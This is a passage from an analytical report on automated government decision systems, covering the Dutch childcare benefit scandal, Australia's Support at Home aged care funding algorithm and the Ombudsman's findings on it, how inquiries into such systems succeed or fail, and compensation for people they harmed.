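Under the repayment rule, a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. Suppose her childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000. She should pay the other €2,000 but has proof of paying only €1,500. The Tax Administration would reclaim the full €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Under a proportional reading, she has accounted for €11,500 of the €12,000, so she keeps about 96% of the benefit and repays €417, about one twenty-fourth of what she would owe under the old rule.

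The rule probably caused most of the financial ruin. If the Tax Administration had removed nationality from the model but kept the rule, it would still have ruined parents over small mistakes, though perhaps different parents. Under a proportional rule, most people the model flagged would have faced an unpleasant check and a modest bill. Selecting people by nationality would still have been wrong, because it put some families under suspicion for reasons unrelated to what they had done.

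It took pressure from several people and organisations to reveal the full extent of the problem. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, fought the Eindhoven parents' cases one by one. In August 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman reported that the Tax Administration had treated 232 of those parents unfairly and recommended compensation. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and *Trouw*, together with a few members of parliament, obtained evidence that the same treatment was much more widespread. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath, and its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, criticised the Tax Administration, ministers, the courts and parliament. The government resigned the following month.

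Neither the committee nor the data protection authority could say how many parents officials had singled out because of their nationality. The links between the debts and later events in families are also uncertain. Local authorities had placed more than a thousand children of affected parents outside the home, which many people blamed on the debts. When Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022, it found no higher rate of child protection measures. This is evidence against a large average effect, but it can't rule out that debt led to the removal of a particular child.

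### An aged care formula without an override

Australia's Support at Home program, which began in November 2025, pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and gardening so that older people can stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person, by phone in about 24% of cases, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority in the queue.

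The funding algorithm is only partly rules-based, though the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes it as rules-based. According to internal papers released in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), the algorithm has three layers. It first considers what the person can do, then how well their needs are already met, and then "compounding factors" that make their case more complex than similar ones. Legal rules set out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations that statisticians fit to data, and these equations are not in the rules.

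The data had to include a target, the amount of help each person needs. No record shows this, so experts estimated it from the assessment answers, as Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains. The article notes that experts can disagree, and that no studies show how well such assessments predict the services people need or what happens to them afterwards. It also argues that the tool combines 11 validated tests, each with its own error, and that these errors compound. They need not, because independent errors partly cancel when a formula combines several measures. An error that all the tests or experts share would not cancel, for instance if they tend to underestimate the needs of people with dementia who live alone.

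Most of the trial data came from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. The consultants judged whether the data were fit for building a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024-25, before it determined any funding directly, but they did not review the model. They said it was an important consideration that a person might still make the final funding decision, and that examining whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person was outside their scope.

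The consultants also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of participants (at most 660 people, based on 22,002 assessments) took the tests for incontinence or depression, probably because few met the criteria. This leaves little data on how these conditions combine with other needs. Assessors also seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the pilot, until the department reminded them.

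In the lead-up to its 2024-25 budget, the government decided to remove assessors' power to override the tool, officials told a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors could override the tool in an earlier, smaller trial with actors playing the older people. From 1 November 2025, they had to accept its classification for ongoing home support. Guidance issued just before that date allowed overrides only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, and made no exception for First Nations people. The algorithm also does not use the assessor's notes. If an assessor writes that a client has twice fallen at night and lain undiscovered until morning, the notes can shape the support plan but not its funding.

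The department had a reason to want less discretion. Officials told the hearing that people with similar needs used to receive very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of packages were approved at the highest level overall, but as many as 60% were in some jurisdictions. Differences in age and health could explain some of that gap but probably not all of it. The officials also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they cannot find a carer.

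A fixed formula gives everyone with the same answers the same funding, but it cannot ensure that two assessors record the same answers for the same person, or that the funding is enough. The department could have dealt with inconsistency by monitoring how assessors used the override, which its software already allowed. Scarr's *Senate Speech* quotes newspaper remarks by Lynda Henderson, who helped develop the tool. Henderson objected to the "ridiculously simplistic" scoring rather than to the questions. She called the ban on overrides the worst thing the government had done.

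### The Ombudsman's findings in October 2026

By April 2026, the tool had drawn hundreds of complaints, and the Ombudsman began to investigate. At first, the office examined the complaints and not the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that this could miss the central issue. One complaint, recounted in SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), concerned a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite serious needs.

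The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. It concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main findings:

- The law gives assessors no authority to replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate.
- Public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to results.
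- The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and published business rules and algorithms, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The report also criticised how the department supervised the organisations that employ assessors. The department had not enforced the quality checks in their contracts or verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News's *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, which summarises a *Guardian* article. This affects how to judge the algorithm, because even a sound formula gives poor results when an unqualified assessor misreads the client.

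According to Orange City Life, Anderson criticised the legal work behind the system, saying the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework". A year earlier, the department had assured assessment organisations in its talking points that the limits on overrides rested on "clear legal guidance". The public cannot compare the two claims because the department withheld parts of the internal emails as legally privileged.

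The Ombudsman also said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more transparent. In October 2025, an official had written that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was not a black box. Both can be right, because even a formula that experts could easily check is opaque until its equations are published. The department released information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

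In its reply, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 completed in 2024-25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Running a formula on 200,000 people shows how many would get each level of funding, but finding errors requires someone to judge independently what those people need.

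The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or how often people received a wrong one. The reviews that people have requested cannot settle either question. Of around 800 requests registered under the new law, the department had finalised 181 by the time of the Senate hearing and changed the decision in 24 of those, or 13%. The remaining requests might turn out very differently, and people who ask for a review are unlikely to be typical. If reviewers have to apply the same prescribed formula, they can correct a wrong answer on the form but not a fault in the formula.

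An agency could measure the error rate directly by having clinicians reassess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results. If they reassessed 400 people and concluded that the tool gave 60 of them too little, the estimate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11.5% to 18.5%. Two clinicians should assess each person separately, because if they disagree with each other as often as they disagree with the tool, the result is weak evidence about the tool.

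The Ombudsman made ten recommendations. One was to change the law so that the official who signs off an assessment can substitute another decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The Senate had already passed an opposition bill to introduce human oversight, which the governing Labor Party opposed, and the minister had promised his own mechanism, as *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reported in July. The government now expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

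A Senate committee has gone further than the government. In its interim report on Support at Home, the committee made 19 recommendations and called for an immediate law change to allow overrides at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. An override would let assessors correct the worst results they see, but the trials of human review described earlier suggest it would need monitoring before it could be counted as a safeguard.

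### What made inquiries succeed or fail

The power to obtain documents made the clearest difference. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, he thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy, because he had seen little evidence that senior officials knew the debts were unlawful. Two years later, the Royal Commission had the legal advice from 2014 and the emails about it. An investigator should ask for legal advice, drafts and staff warnings as well as final policies, and ask officials to confirm in writing that nothing relevant is missing.

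The technical access an inquiry needs depends on the fault it is investigating. Showing that income averaging was wrong required only arithmetic and the text of the law. The Dutch data protection authority had to look inside the Tax Administration's systems, because parents could not see that nationality affected their scores. Testing the aged care tool for clinical errors would require its equations and new assessments by clinicians, and few ombudsmen have the staff for that.

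An inquiry's scope matters as much as its powers, partly because people tend to assume that it approved whatever it did not examine. The Ombudsman's 2017 report did not rule on whether averaging was lawful, but ministers used it to defend the practice. Taylor Fry did not examine whether the tool could work without a human decision-maker, but officials later cited the same 22,000 assessments when staff asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would be right. An inquiry can make such misuse harder by listing on the first page of its report what it did not test.

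The Senate Standing Committees on Community Affairs' *Support at Home Program* sets out terms of reference that include prices, financial hardship, remote areas and the effect on hospitals. This wide scope lets the committee see how problems combine. For example, the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) attributes older people's faster decline to a combination of long waits, flaws in the tool, charges to clients and rising prices. But the wide scope also makes it harder to say how much of the decline is due to the algorithm. If a person deteriorates while waiting for an assessment, the programme has harmed her but the algorithm has not, because it has not yet been applied to her.

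An inquiry can more easily ask unwelcome questions when it is independent. Taylor Fry worked for the department whose data it reviewed, within limits the department set. The Royal Commission was independent of the officials it questioned, but it existed only because the government elected in 2022 chose to investigate its predecessor's scheme. The Dutch committee was made up of members of parliament, but it still blamed parliament for passing a law that left too little room for fairness.

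Even a successful inquiry may not change much. The Commonwealth Ombudsman acknowledges that it cannot make agencies carry out its recommendations. Its main tool is follow-up. According to its fact sheet, agencies have to say whether they accept each recommendation, and the office then monitors and reports on what they do. The finding that the health department had not carried out two Robodebt recommendations more than three years after the Royal Commission made them shows why checking is useful and how limited a power to advise is.

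### Repairing past harm

Changing a system protects the next claimant but does nothing for the people it has already hurt. Xiao, Zou and colleagues, in *What Comes After Harm* (2025), examined what happened after 1,060 incidents in a public database of controversies over AI and automation. They read 200 cases closely to draw up a list of responses, then used a language model to look for each response in the full set:

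| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Any acknowledgement of the harm | 54% |
| Any attribution of responsibility | 47% |
| Any remedy | 25% |
| Any reform | 20% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Withdrawal of the product or feature | 4% |

The most common response, found in 51% of incidents, was a statement from the organisation that had caused the harm. The figures support the conclusion that organisations issue statements much more often than they pay compensation, but the small percentages are rough. The database relies mostly on news reports, which miss private settlements, and the language model's labels for responses matched those of human coders in 87% of checks. If the model wrongly recorded compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the roughly 64 compensation cases would be false. Some incidents may also have had no identifiable victim to compensate.

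Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are unusual in how much their governments have paid. The Australian government announced refunds in 2020 and agreed later that year to pay a further A$112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time they had been without their money. Divided equally among 400,000 people, that would be A$280 each before legal costs. After the Royal Commission's evidence became public, lawyers reopened the case, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval. That would be roughly A$1,000 each for 450,000 people.

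A refund alone does not put a person back where she would have been. Suppose the woman in the averaging example paid her A$5,200 false debt in 2017 and got it back in 2020. At 5% simple interest, she has still lost A$780. If she gave up her car to pay the debt and then lost a job she could no longer reach, her loss is much larger, and she would have to prove each step years later.

The Dutch government tried to avoid that burden by giving every parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000, whatever her losses. A flat sum is quick to calculate and spares people from reliving the events, but it matches few parents' actual losses. It gives a parent who lost €5,000 six times that amount and covers less than half of an €80,000 loss. Parents with larger losses can claim more, but these assessments have taken years. Paying a flat sum first and assessing larger claims afterwards still seems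 better than making everybody wait for an exact figure.

It also matters whether victims have to ask for redress. Australia used its own records to find the people it owed refunds, but most Dutch parents had to ask to be recognised as victims, and people who had lost all trust in the Tax Administration were reluctant to do so. If the independent review finds a fault in the aged care formula, the department could use its own records too. It holds the answers from every assessment, so it could run them through a corrected formula and raise the funding of everyone who had received too little, though it could not give back the months of help they had missed.
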